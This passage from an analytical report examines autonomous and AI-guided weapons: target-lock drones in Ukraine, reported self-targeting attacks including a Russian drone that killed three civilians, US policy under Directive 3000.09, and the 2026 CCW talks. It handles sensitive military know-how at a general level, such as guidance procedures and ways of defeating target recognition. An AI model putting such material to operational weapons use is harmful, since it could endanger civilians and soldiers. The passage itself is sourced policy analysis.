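A piloted drone is normally more predictable than one that finds its own target, because a person can see the target and break off the attack until the last moment. But under heavy jamming, the pilot cannot predict whether the drone will reach the target or where it will come down.

### Guidance after a human has picked the target

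Both armies now routinely use drones that can finish an attack without the pilot. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the screen and marks it.
2. Software on the drone follows the marked shape from one video image to the next and steers towards it.
3. If the link fails, the drone continues to the target.

VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes an attack near the village of Borysivka, where a Russian drone crew was thought to be hiding in abandoned warehouses. Two pilots tried to hit the site with ordinary drones and lost both to jamming. A third pilot used a Bumblebee, a drone with onboard guidance, and marked a warehouse before handing control to the drone. The Bumblebee lost its link near the ground but still hit the wall. It is unclear whether anyone was hurt. According to the manufacturer, Bumblebees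 had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025.

Such guidance can also help when something other than jamming interrupts a drone's link to its pilot. The Hornet, a longer-range drone, communicates with its pilot by satellite, and a steep dive can turn its antenna away from the satellite. A Ukrainian analyst and former drone pilot quoted by the news agency UNIAN called target lock very useful for that reason.

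Once the link is lost, the pilot can no longer call off the attack, but the pilot would have lost control of the drone even without onboard guidance. The guidance therefore makes the result easier to predict and takes away little control that the pilot could have kept. The software could still lose the marked target and follow something similar nearby.

### How much guidance improves the hit rate

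Operators told Bondar that most missions with cheap FPV drones had a 10 to 15 per cent chance of success, while highly skilled pilots succeeded 30 to 50 per cent of the time. She puts the success rate with onboard guidance at 70 to 80 per cent. The last two columns of the table follow from these rates.

| Type of mission | Hit rate | Average drones per hit | Drones needed for a 90% chance of at least one hit |
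|---|---|---|---|
| Most piloted missions | 10–15% | 7–10 | 15–22 |
| Highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | 2–3 | 4–7 |
| Onboard guidance | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 | 2 |

The last column is calculated as if each drone succeeds or fails independently, but a jammer that stops the first drone will probably stop the next one too. So a commander who sends 15 piloted drones may still get no hits.

Bondar's figures come from interviews, not a controlled comparison. Manufacturers benefit from high numbers, and crews may have saved their guided drones for easier or more visible targets. A hit also means only that the drone landed within what operators call a reasonable radius, and such a hit may not disable a tank. Even so, the gap is large enough that it would remain if the figures were somewhat exaggerated.

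The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, claims that its guidance module multiplies hit rates by two to five, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. That range roughly matches the gap in Bondar's figures between guided drones and those flown by skilled and ordinary pilots. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that dozens of Ukrainian units use the company's drone, whose computer takes over for the last 500 metres.

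In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry tested guided drones from seven manufacturers. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. According to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, a team passed if it hit the vehicle in at least two of three attempts, and six of the seven teams passed.

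The results are compatible with Bondar's figures but do not confirm them. A drone with a true hit rate of 75 per cent would pass such a test 84 per cent of the time, but one with a rate of 50 per cent would pass half the time. The published criteria also do not mention jamming or civilian vehicles that the software might confuse with the target.

The ministry also said that hits with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, according to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*. The increase could reflect more guided drones rather than better ones. Their use has grown. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. By September 2026 its units were using more than 70 models of systems with AI or computer vision.

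### Fibre-optic drones

A fibre-optic drone carries a spool of thin glass fibre that unwinds behind it. The video and the pilot's commands travel along the fibre as light, so a radio jammer cannot interrupt them. The drone also sends out no radio signal that could reveal its position or the pilot's. But the fibre adds weight, limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

Russia was the first to use these drones on a large scale, but it also found ways to keep its pilots connected. In 2025 Russian forces began using groups of drones that relay each other's signals, and they relied on this method more after SpaceX cut off their unauthorised satellite terminals in February 2026. The invented example in which jamming led a force to switch from piloted drones to an autonomous swarm left out the option of looking for a better link before giving up human control.

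Armies accept the drawbacks of fibre-optic drones because they value a pilot who can see the target until impact. They may value this mainly because pilots still find targets better than software does, rather than because they distrust machines. The fibre doesn't reduce the number of pilots an army needs, and pilots have become prime targets. If armies keep buying fibre-optic drones once software finds targets as well as pilots do, that will be better evidence that they value control for its own sake.

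### Systems that choose their own targets

When a pilot marks a target and the drone follows it, a person has chosen what to attack, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon in the sense that matters most here. A few systems search an area themselves for anything that matches what they have learned to recognise. The two kinds of drone can look identical, because they may have the same frame, camera and computer and differ only in their software.

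The first detailed claim of such an attack by Ukraine concerns a test in about mid-2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, whose company supplied the technology, described it to *New Scientist* in an interview reproduced in Crooks and Liars' *Ukraine Reveals Fully-Autonomous Drones Have Killed Their First Russians* (2026). Ten quadcopters flew for about ten minutes, covering three to five kilometres towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They then switched to what he called "Terminator mode" and attacked whatever their software recognised as a target within a set area. Nobody could watch the video or stop them. Ukrainian crews later inspected the area with piloted drones and, according to Kokhanovskyy, found a couple of dead soldiers and one destroyed truck.

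There is no video of the attack, only what operators saw afterwards through the piloted drones, and on an active front other weapons could have caused the same damage. Kokhanovskyy also makes drones for a living and wants permission to use more autonomy. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) therefore treats the story as unconfirmed. If it is true, two soldiers and a truck were a modest result for ten drones.

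Fedorov said in July 2026 that Ukraine had recently tested another fully autonomous system, against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* mentions the tests but not their results.

Experts disagree about whether the Hornet finds its own targets. Nick Brown of the defence information company Janes, quoted by Teslova (2026) in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, says that Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards a rough area more than 100 miles away, where they use AI trained on thousands of hours of footage to find Russian military targets. If that is how Ukraine normally uses them, autonomous attacks are already common. But the former pilot quoted by UNIAN says that all systems now in the field keep a person involved to a large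 extent, and that the Hornet's software finishes attacks on targets its operator has chosen. Both could be right if crews use the Hornet in different ways, but the public evidence does not show how often a person approves its targets.

The best-documented case is a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which Kramer (2026) investigated in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Operators sent a small Molniya drone, one of about six, towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. The drone had no radio link to them, and its software was supposed to pick the exact target when it arrived, most likely propane tanks. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit the wall and exploded near people sheltering there, killing three of them.

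The evidence for this attack is much stronger than the evidence for the Ukrainian test. Investigators recovered drones with no antennas for communicating with an operator. The drones contained a small commercial computer, and its maker, Nvidia, confirmed the model from photographs. Its data were not encrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could read the terrain images used for navigation and the types of object the software was trained to attack. The specialists work for one side in the war, but Bondar also considers the computer the best proof that Russia is experimenting with autonomous targeting. She calls this the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

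The drone's flight seems to have failed, not its target recognition. Even a perfect flight would have endangered civilians, because people had sent the drone to a petrol station in a city. Some other Russian test drones failed to explode. The defenders have also tried to make target recognition fail by propping plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks.

Russia has used other drones with similar computers, including the V2U, which entered combat in February 2025. Russia tested self-targeting on the V2U for months before it began AI-guided Molniya flights in May 2026. The table lists the main reports on both sides.

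| System | First reported use | Number | Known limits | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian "Terminator" quadcopters | About mid-2024 | 10 | Set area, short flight | Two soldiers and a truck, by the maker's account |
| Russian V2U | February 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Months of self-targeting trials |
| Ukrainian Hornet | By May 2026 | Possibly hundreds | Rough area, Russian military equipment | Many strikes on supply routes, degree of autonomy disputed |
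| Ukrainian system in Crimea | 2026 | Unknown | Fuel stores and military equipment | Unknown |
| Russian Molniya | May 2026 | About 6 in the July attack | Route to a chosen site, trained object types | Three civilians dead |

None of these accounts mentions friendly losses, but this is weak evidence of safety because the tests were few and armies seldom publicise such accidents. The locations probably also helped protect friendly troops. The quadcopters searched only after flying several kilometres towards the Russian side, and the Zaporizhzhia and Crimea attacks took place well away from the attackers' own troops. This distance keeps *q* low in the decision rule, although in Zaporizhzhia civilians were in danger instead.

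Other reports of autonomy concern narrower tasks. According to Firstpost's summary of a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* account, three Ukrainian drones flew to a Russian position and decided among themselves when to strike, but the account does not show that they chose the position. In Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian air bases, people chose the bases and planned the routes. Ukraine says some drones that lost their signal continued along those routes and set off their warheads when they detected targets.

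By November 2026, activists were describing autonomous strikes in some instances but no widespread rollout, the Associated Press reported (WFTV, 2026). About ten days later, Bondar told a webinar that drones able to work with little or no human intervention were still short of their promise (*Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*, Defense Daily). The change since March 2025 is smaller than the headlines might suggest. Bondar told Nover that month that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield (*In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*).

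### The disputed case in Libya

Some writers date the first autonomous attack to Libya in 2020. In 2021 a panel of experts told the UN Security Council that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had pursued retreating fighters with drones and other weapons, including the Turkish Kargu-2. The panel said these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not show that anyone had used the Kargu-2 in that way. The manufacturer said an operator had to approve each attack, and the Ukrainian news site Glavcom notes that nobody has confirmed a death. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia had the software itself, but the Libyan evidence shows only that a drone that may have been capable of autonomous attack was present in a war.

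### Caution, cost or immature technology

Cost is the weakest explanation for the slow spread of full autonomy. The Russian computer sells from $249. The Fourth Law's module sells from $150 and adds 10 to 20 per cent to the price of a drone. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) gives a lower price for the module, $50 to $100. At a hit rate of 15 per cent, a $1,000 drone costs about $6,700 per hit. With a $150 module and a hit rate of 75 per cent, the cost falls to about $1,500. A drone that already has a camera and computer for target lock mainly needs different software to choose its own targets. Training data and testing may be expensive, but an army that buys millions of drones could probably afford them.

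There is better evidence that the technology is immature. Bondar gave this as the main reason drones lacked full autonomy in 2025, citing sensors that failed in bad weather and software that struggled to follow fast or camouflaged targets. Anthony King of the University of Exeter, quoted by Glavcom, thinks human control is more effective at this stage of the war. If he is right, a commander loses little effectiveness by keeping a human pilot.

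Kokhanovskyy says that Ukraine did not repeat the 2024 test on a larger scale because the defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. A Ukrainian major who took no part in the test told *New Scientist* that his unit always keeps an operator involved, to comply with the law of war and avoid civilian casualties. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that if something goes wrong while a drone is flying 200 kilometres alone, it could endanger friendly forces as well as civilians.

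Caution and immaturity are hard to separate because immature technology may itself make a force cautious. If it does, consistent with the predictability argument, the restraint will end as the software improves. Caution based on law or morality should last longer. Kokhanovskyy says that officials are already discussing with companies whether to relax the ban. If they relax it after trials show fewer errors, the technology was probably the main obstacle. They must have another reason if they keep the ban even though machines do as well as pilots.

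Comparing the two armies would also help, because they fight under similar conditions and can buy similar computers, but outsiders know of no Russian rule like Ukraine's. If the ban is holding Ukraine back, Russia should field self-targeting drones much faster. So far, public reports describe mostly trials on the Russian side, which suggests that the technology is holding back both armies. But Russia's reported trials have exposed civilians in a Ukrainian city to the drones' mistakes, so Russia's fear of harming its own troops would not have been much of an obstacle there.

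Interceptors that chase Russia's long-range Shahed attack drones may offer the clearest test of whether immature technology is the only obstacle to weapons that attack without human approval. A Shahed in the open sky is easier to recognise than a soldier in a ruined town, and there are usually fewer civilians nearby to hit by mistake, so these interceptors should be among the first to attack without approval if technology is the only obstacle. But the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal reports that Ukraine's rules still require a person to confirm the final attack, even though Kokhanovskyy, who is developing such interceptors, is keen to remove that step.

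## United States policy on autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2026

Since 2012, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has set out what developers must show before the armed forces can field an autonomous weapon. It turns the preference for predictable weapons into a procedure, with required tests and senior officials who must approve the results. Unlike Ukraine's defence ministry, the United States does not forbid full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, though many news reports get this wrong (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In 2026 the Trump administration put much more weight on speed and ordered a new version of the directive.

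### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), aimed to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or objects that commanders did not mean to strike. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 but kept this aim. Horowitz, who oversaw the revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

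Under the revised text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will:

- work as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures;
- complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intends, or else stop or ask the operator for more input;
- be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

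A weapon must be predictable to work as anticipated, and the limits on time and area reduce the damage when a prediction is wrong.

The directive's glossary defines "minimise" loosely, as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It does not mean avoiding risk by never attacking. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level. In terms of the decision rule, officials may accept a fairly high chance of blowback if they value the mission enough. They could therefore become more tolerant of risk without amending the directive.

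Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, the officials check the design and the test plans. Before fielding, they check the test results, the operators' training, and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does something unexpected. They also check that someone will monitor the weapon in service for changes in its surroundings or data that could cause failures. If its algorithms, targets or operating environment later change substantially, the weapon has to go through both reviews again. This is sensible, since retraining can introduce new errors.

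The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from senior review and does not cover some others at all. The table shows how its rules would apply to a few examples.

| Weapon | Senior review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that follows a vehicle its pilot has marked | No | A person selected the target |
| Phalanx gun or Patriot battery that fires automatically at incoming missiles while an operator supervises | No | It defends a crewed ship or base against objects, in sudden or massed attacks |
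| Missile that searches an area for any enemy radar | Yes | The missile selects the target, and a person who names only a type of target has not selected one |
| Drone that searches for enemy soldiers | Yes | The drone selects the target |
| Landmine or computer worm | No | The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons |

Supervised defences' exemption from the senior reviews covers the Patriot missile system, although Patriot batteries killed three British and American aircrew in 2003. Exempt weapons must still pass the ordinary tests and a legal review. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews for any weapon if there is an urgent military need.

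The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which people may exercise when they decide where and when to launch. It does not require a person to approve each attack. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, pointed out that even Pentagon officials often cite a requirement for a human in the loop that does not exist.

Outsiders cannot tell how much restraint the directive has imposed, or whether its reviewers have stopped any unpredictable weapons. Officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

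### The January strategy and the dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 states that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely an AI system does what its makers and users intend. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, also described testing barriers as operational risks, a category that includes faulty weapons.

The strategy is meant to make the whole department "AI-first", including its office work. An AI system's error in office work may only waste some time, but an error in a weapon can kill the people using it. The strategy's comparison may therefore be right for most of the Pentagon's AI but wrong for its weapons.

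Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon also decided to require its suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. This brought it into conflict with Anthropic, which refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Claude was the first commercial large language model that the government authorised for classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*.

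Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The company also wanted humans to make the final decision to use force. Amodei's reliability argument resembles the predictability argument, but it was made by a supplier, and the customer disagreed. Unlike a moral objection to letting machines decide, it would no longer apply once the models became reliable enough.

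The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits on 27 February. The administration then declared the company a "supply chain risk" and moved to cancel all its federal contracts. Anthropic challenged this in two lawsuits.

The government's answer was mainly about who should decide how Claude is used, not whether Claude was reliable. Its contract policy leaves the choice among lawful uses to the government, and a presidential memorandum in June added that no company may have the power to disable an AI system that American forces depend on. This requirement is also partly about predictability, because a commander cannot plan operations that depend on software its maker might switch off during a war.

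Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) calls the rejection a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The rejection is weaker evidence of this than it may seem, since the Pentagon could object to a supplier's veto without planning to build the weapons. But the dispute did remove one outside check on such plans.

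The dispute remains unresolved. By late October Anthropic had asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge to the supply chain designation, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. Such requests usually follow a loss before a smaller panel of judges. The government has not stopped using Anthropic's models altogether. In June the National Security Agency was reportedly using Claude Mythos, one of the company's most capable models, and the presidential memorandum allows exceptions of up to a year for suppliers the government would otherwise drop.

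### The April targeting doctrine

In April the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine on choosing targets but did not announce it. Bloomberg reporters later reviewed the document, and NDTV carried their story. According to the doctrine, a human now initiates each action, but future forces may have "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also states that the speed of future warfare and enemies' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

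Humans already monitor Patriot batteries that fire in automatic mode, but in April 2003 nobody stopped the interceptor that killed the navy pilot Nathan White. The doctrine extends this kind of monitoring from missile defence to the choice of targets in general, where there is often more time to think but also a greater risk of hitting civilians.

The doctrine describes a possible future and does not authorise any particular weapon. It warns, among other things, against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It says that AI raises moral and legal dilemmas that call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not supply any.

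When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The official did not say which decisions are critical, and Directive 3000.09 does not require the Pentagon to continue the practice the official described. The Phalanx gun can select and fire at a missile by itself, so the second statement is accurate only if the Pentagon does not count such older automation as AI.

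### The June memorandum and the missing directive

On 5 June Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year after that. It also directed national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI.

The same memorandum requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines a robust system as one that keeps performing outside the conditions its makers intended. This is a demanding standard for software trained on data, and Shaya's vehicle recogniser, which did so badly in unfamiliar scenes, would fall far short of it. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. It does not list predictability separately, but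 people could largely predict a system that had all four qualities.

Horowitz told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change", and that the Pentagon had already announced an update to the directive. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, approved of the memorandum's emphasis on testing and control. He thought 90 days would be enough for modest changes but not for an overhaul, and warned that speed without proper testing was "a catastrophe waiting to happen".

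In a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that weakening the directive could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths in countries that host American forces. A host country might then close its bases or airspace to the United States. Gallego thought this gave enemies a reason to cause such accidents deliberately, by deceiving weapons that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

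If Gallego is right, the United States has a selfish reason to protect at least some foreign civilians, because harming them could lead to the loss of a base. This reason is much weaker for civilians in an enemy country, where the United States has no bases to lose. In the decision rule, the loss of a base belongs under *H*, not *C*.

Analysts also disagreed about what the directive should cover. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Matt Mande argue that software that selects targets and assigns weapons to them should count as an autonomous weapon if no person intervenes. Otherwise the Pentagon might test each drone but not the program that assigns targets to hundreds of them. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours a more limited update.

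The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon had not published a new directive by the end of that month, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a summary of *Washington Post* reporting in the Romanian newspaper *Adevărul*. There seems to have been no public word of its release by early December either. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the directive privately, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The 2023 version is the latest that the public can read, and outsiders do not know what a new one would change.

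### Counter-drone weapons and the risk of delay

On 28 September Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up approval of weapons that shoot down or disable drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists its main principles, including that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. If a request goes unanswered for 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office.

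Hegseth reissued the memorandum on 5 November with corrections, mostly about which lawyers should handle the reviews. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". An official who holds back a counter-drone weapon for fear of hitting friendly forces, as American commanders did with Patriot in 2003, must now justify that decision in writing.

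The memorandum still requires testing, and officials may give interim approval only when tests indicate low or manageable risk. According to the Pentagon's announcement, reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the rules for using these weapons have not changed and the memorandum does not authorise compromises to safety.

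The memorandum now forbids two services from repeating the same safety review of the same weapon unless a material change creates a new risk. This saves time and looks harmless when a second review would add little. For a learning system, however, a new location may be a material change even if the weapon and its task stay the same. The safety of the rule therefore depends largely on whether officials treat a move to a different base as a reason to test again.

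Delaying defences against drones is also more immediately dangerous than delaying many other weapons. Unidentified drones have been flying over American bases, sometimes apparently in coordinated swarms, so a base without defences is at risk while officials deliberate. The case for haste is less clear for a weapon that the United States would need only in a future war.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

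On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer and begin operating by 1 October 2027. Hegseth called the effort to create the command Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English archers defeated a larger French army.

Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memorandum of 30 November that sets three dates:

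| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the armed forces and tell the services to create careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress on the command's powers over purchasing and other matters |
| 7 January 2027 | Send Trump the Pentagon's choice of commander |

The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), thinks the president can create the command under existing law, but that Congress may have to grant some of the powers Hegseth wants. Bondar and Mande report that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body founded in late 2025, began with $225 million, and that the budget request for 2027 was about $54 billion.

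The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* explains the rush by noting that adversaries make millions of unmanned systems a year and that the United States has been slow to field them at scale.

Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead Project Agincourt, wrote in a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* that competitions, exercises and combat would determine which systems to expand and which to cut. This approach should expose weapons that often fail, including some that looked good on paper. It is less likely to expose rare failures, which even hundreds of exercises without a failure cannot rule out. If such a fault first appears in combat, it may kill soldiers or civilians before anyone knows about it.

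### A higher price for delay

The public record suggests that the Pentagon still values predictability but now considers the delay needed to achieve it more harmful. Suppose, as an invented example, that six more months of testing would reduce the chance that a new swarm kills friendly troops from 10 to 2 per cent, and that officials rate the harm of such an accident at 500 points. The testing then prevents an expected 0.08 × 500 = 40 points of harm. If officials rate each month without the swarm at 5 points, the delay does 30 points of harm and the force finishes the tests. If they rate each month at 10 points and the accident still at 500, the delay does 60 points of harm and the force fields the swarm at once.

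None of the public documents allows the Pentagon to abandon predictability by fielding weapons without regard to how often they might attack the wrong target. The Pentagon has not publicly withdrawn the 2023 directive, the June memorandum requires testing, and the counter-drone memorandum makes interim approval depend on test results. In September the United States and Russia had the words "predictably" and "reliably" removed from a draft international text, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, but a government may want predictable weapons and still refuse a legal duty to have them.

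Giving more weight to the risk of delay can be reasonable, particularly for a force under attack. But officials can weigh that risk against the risk of a faulty weapon only if they have a fair idea of both. The danger of delay is easy to notice when drones are flying over a base, while a rare fault in a weapon stays hidden until somebody looks for it. A policy that discourages long tests therefore leaves officials knowing less about the risk they are accepting.

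A Government Accountability Office survey suggests that this knowledge is already incomplete. The office questioned officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, which included tools for identifying targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials had identified risks in operational use. Four said their projects' requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, which call for testing and monitoring. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.

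Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage, when a team might not yet have a monitoring plan. But the office that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and the auditors thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. If nobody monitors a weapon in service, its users may not learn that *q* is higher than they assumed, and delay will still seem the greater risk.

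## The Geneva talks and the proposal to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons

If armed forces do not want unpredictable weapons, their governments should lose little by agreeing to ban them. The CCW talks in Geneva, where states began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, offer a test of this. Since 2021 the ICRC has urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. In September 2026 states agreed by consensus on the elements of a possible agreement, but only after deleting the references to predictability.

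### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons if "their effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". The ban would depend on both a weapon's design and how a force uses it, so the same missile might be legal in open ocean and illegal near a busy port.

The proposal builds on the ban on indiscriminate attacks, which already requires some foresight. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that requiring predictability and reliability would put that ban into practice and make human control meaningful. An operator who decides to launch a weapon without knowing what it will do has very little control over it.

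The ICRC wants two other rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which they would not endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The other would allow the remaining autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be back in civilian use by the time an autonomous weapon finds it. This rule would make attacks more predictable without anyone having to measure how predictable the weapon is.

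### Three drafts

A group of government experts, led by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked on the text from 2024 to 2026. It had to draft elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether this would be a treaty or something weaker. A single objection could remove any phrase. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the talks, Pakistan's delegate recalls a 2023 session that ran until one or two in the morning, when delegates deleted almost everything from that year's report.

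The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited". It did not contain the words "predictable" or "reliable". At an online consultation in January, some participants complained that previously agreed wording on predictability, reliability and traceability had disappeared, according to Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. The complaint was partly about wording rather than substance, since the draft still asked states to ensure that users could adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects. But the word "reliable" would have added something, because users can correctly anticipate that a weapon will fail one time in five, and a rule that required only foresight might let them use it.

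At the March session Belgium's delegate said that military commanders "demand systems that provide predictable and controllable effects", because they will have to answer for any mistakes. Belgium used this first premise of the predictability argument to argue for international rules rather than against them. Varella (2026) recounts in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the United States objected to the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations thought this was too weak.

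The missing words were back in the July draft, which required that a weapon identify, select and attack targets in an adequately predictable and reliable way. When in den Bosch presented a revised version on 3 September, he acknowledged that some delegations did not think the two terms were agreed in the law of war or had a shared meaning. According to the United Nations transcript, he had kept them because they mattered to many other delegations, and had added explanations of what each required. The experts adopted a final text the next day that left out both terms.

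| Text | Predictability and reliability | Ban on effects users cannot foresee | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 draft | Neither word appears, but users should be able to anticipate and control effects | Yes | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
| July 2026 draft | Targeting functions must be adequately predictable and reliable | Yes | Human judgement and control, with detailed measures |
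| Text adopted on 4 September 2026 | Neither word appears, but people must be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects | No | "Control and human judgment", without some of the earlier measures |

Speakers discussed the adopted text a week later, at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The ICRC regretted that the ban on unpredictable weapons "was not retained". Brazil, Mexico, Cuba, Norway and Ireland also regretted the loss of the wording on predictability. Brazil said all the previous versions had contained it, but the December draft had not.

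Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The phrase "human judgement and control" became "control and human judgment", perhaps because of the American objection. The final wording does not strictly say that a human must have the control, but Human Rights Watch and several governments read it as requiring human control.

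The December draft asked states to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during a mission. The deletion of this provision may matter more than the word "predictability", because the provision set a concrete limit on weapons that keep learning after launch, which are among the hardest to predict. Norway said that a similar requirement for human authorisation did not make it into the final text.

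The experts did agree on a definition, after years of trying. It covers any system that "is capable of" identifying, selecting and attacking targets by itself, whatever its makers intended it for. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained that the definition applies when people name only a category of target and leave the weapon to choose within it, but not when they have picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. Like the Pentagon's directive, the definition therefore covers a missile that searches for any enemy radar.

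### The November conference

The CCW's members met from 16 November to decide what to do with this text. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, 70 of them among the CCW's 128 members. In October, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly had supported a call for negotiations. A vote there commits a government to less than a treaty would, but support had grown a great deal since the end of 2016, when only 19 states were calling for a ban, according to *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an essay written after that year's talks.

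Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open negotiations on a binding agreement. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted such rules quickly, but that the United States, Israel and Russia opposed them. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, and the talks ran past 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

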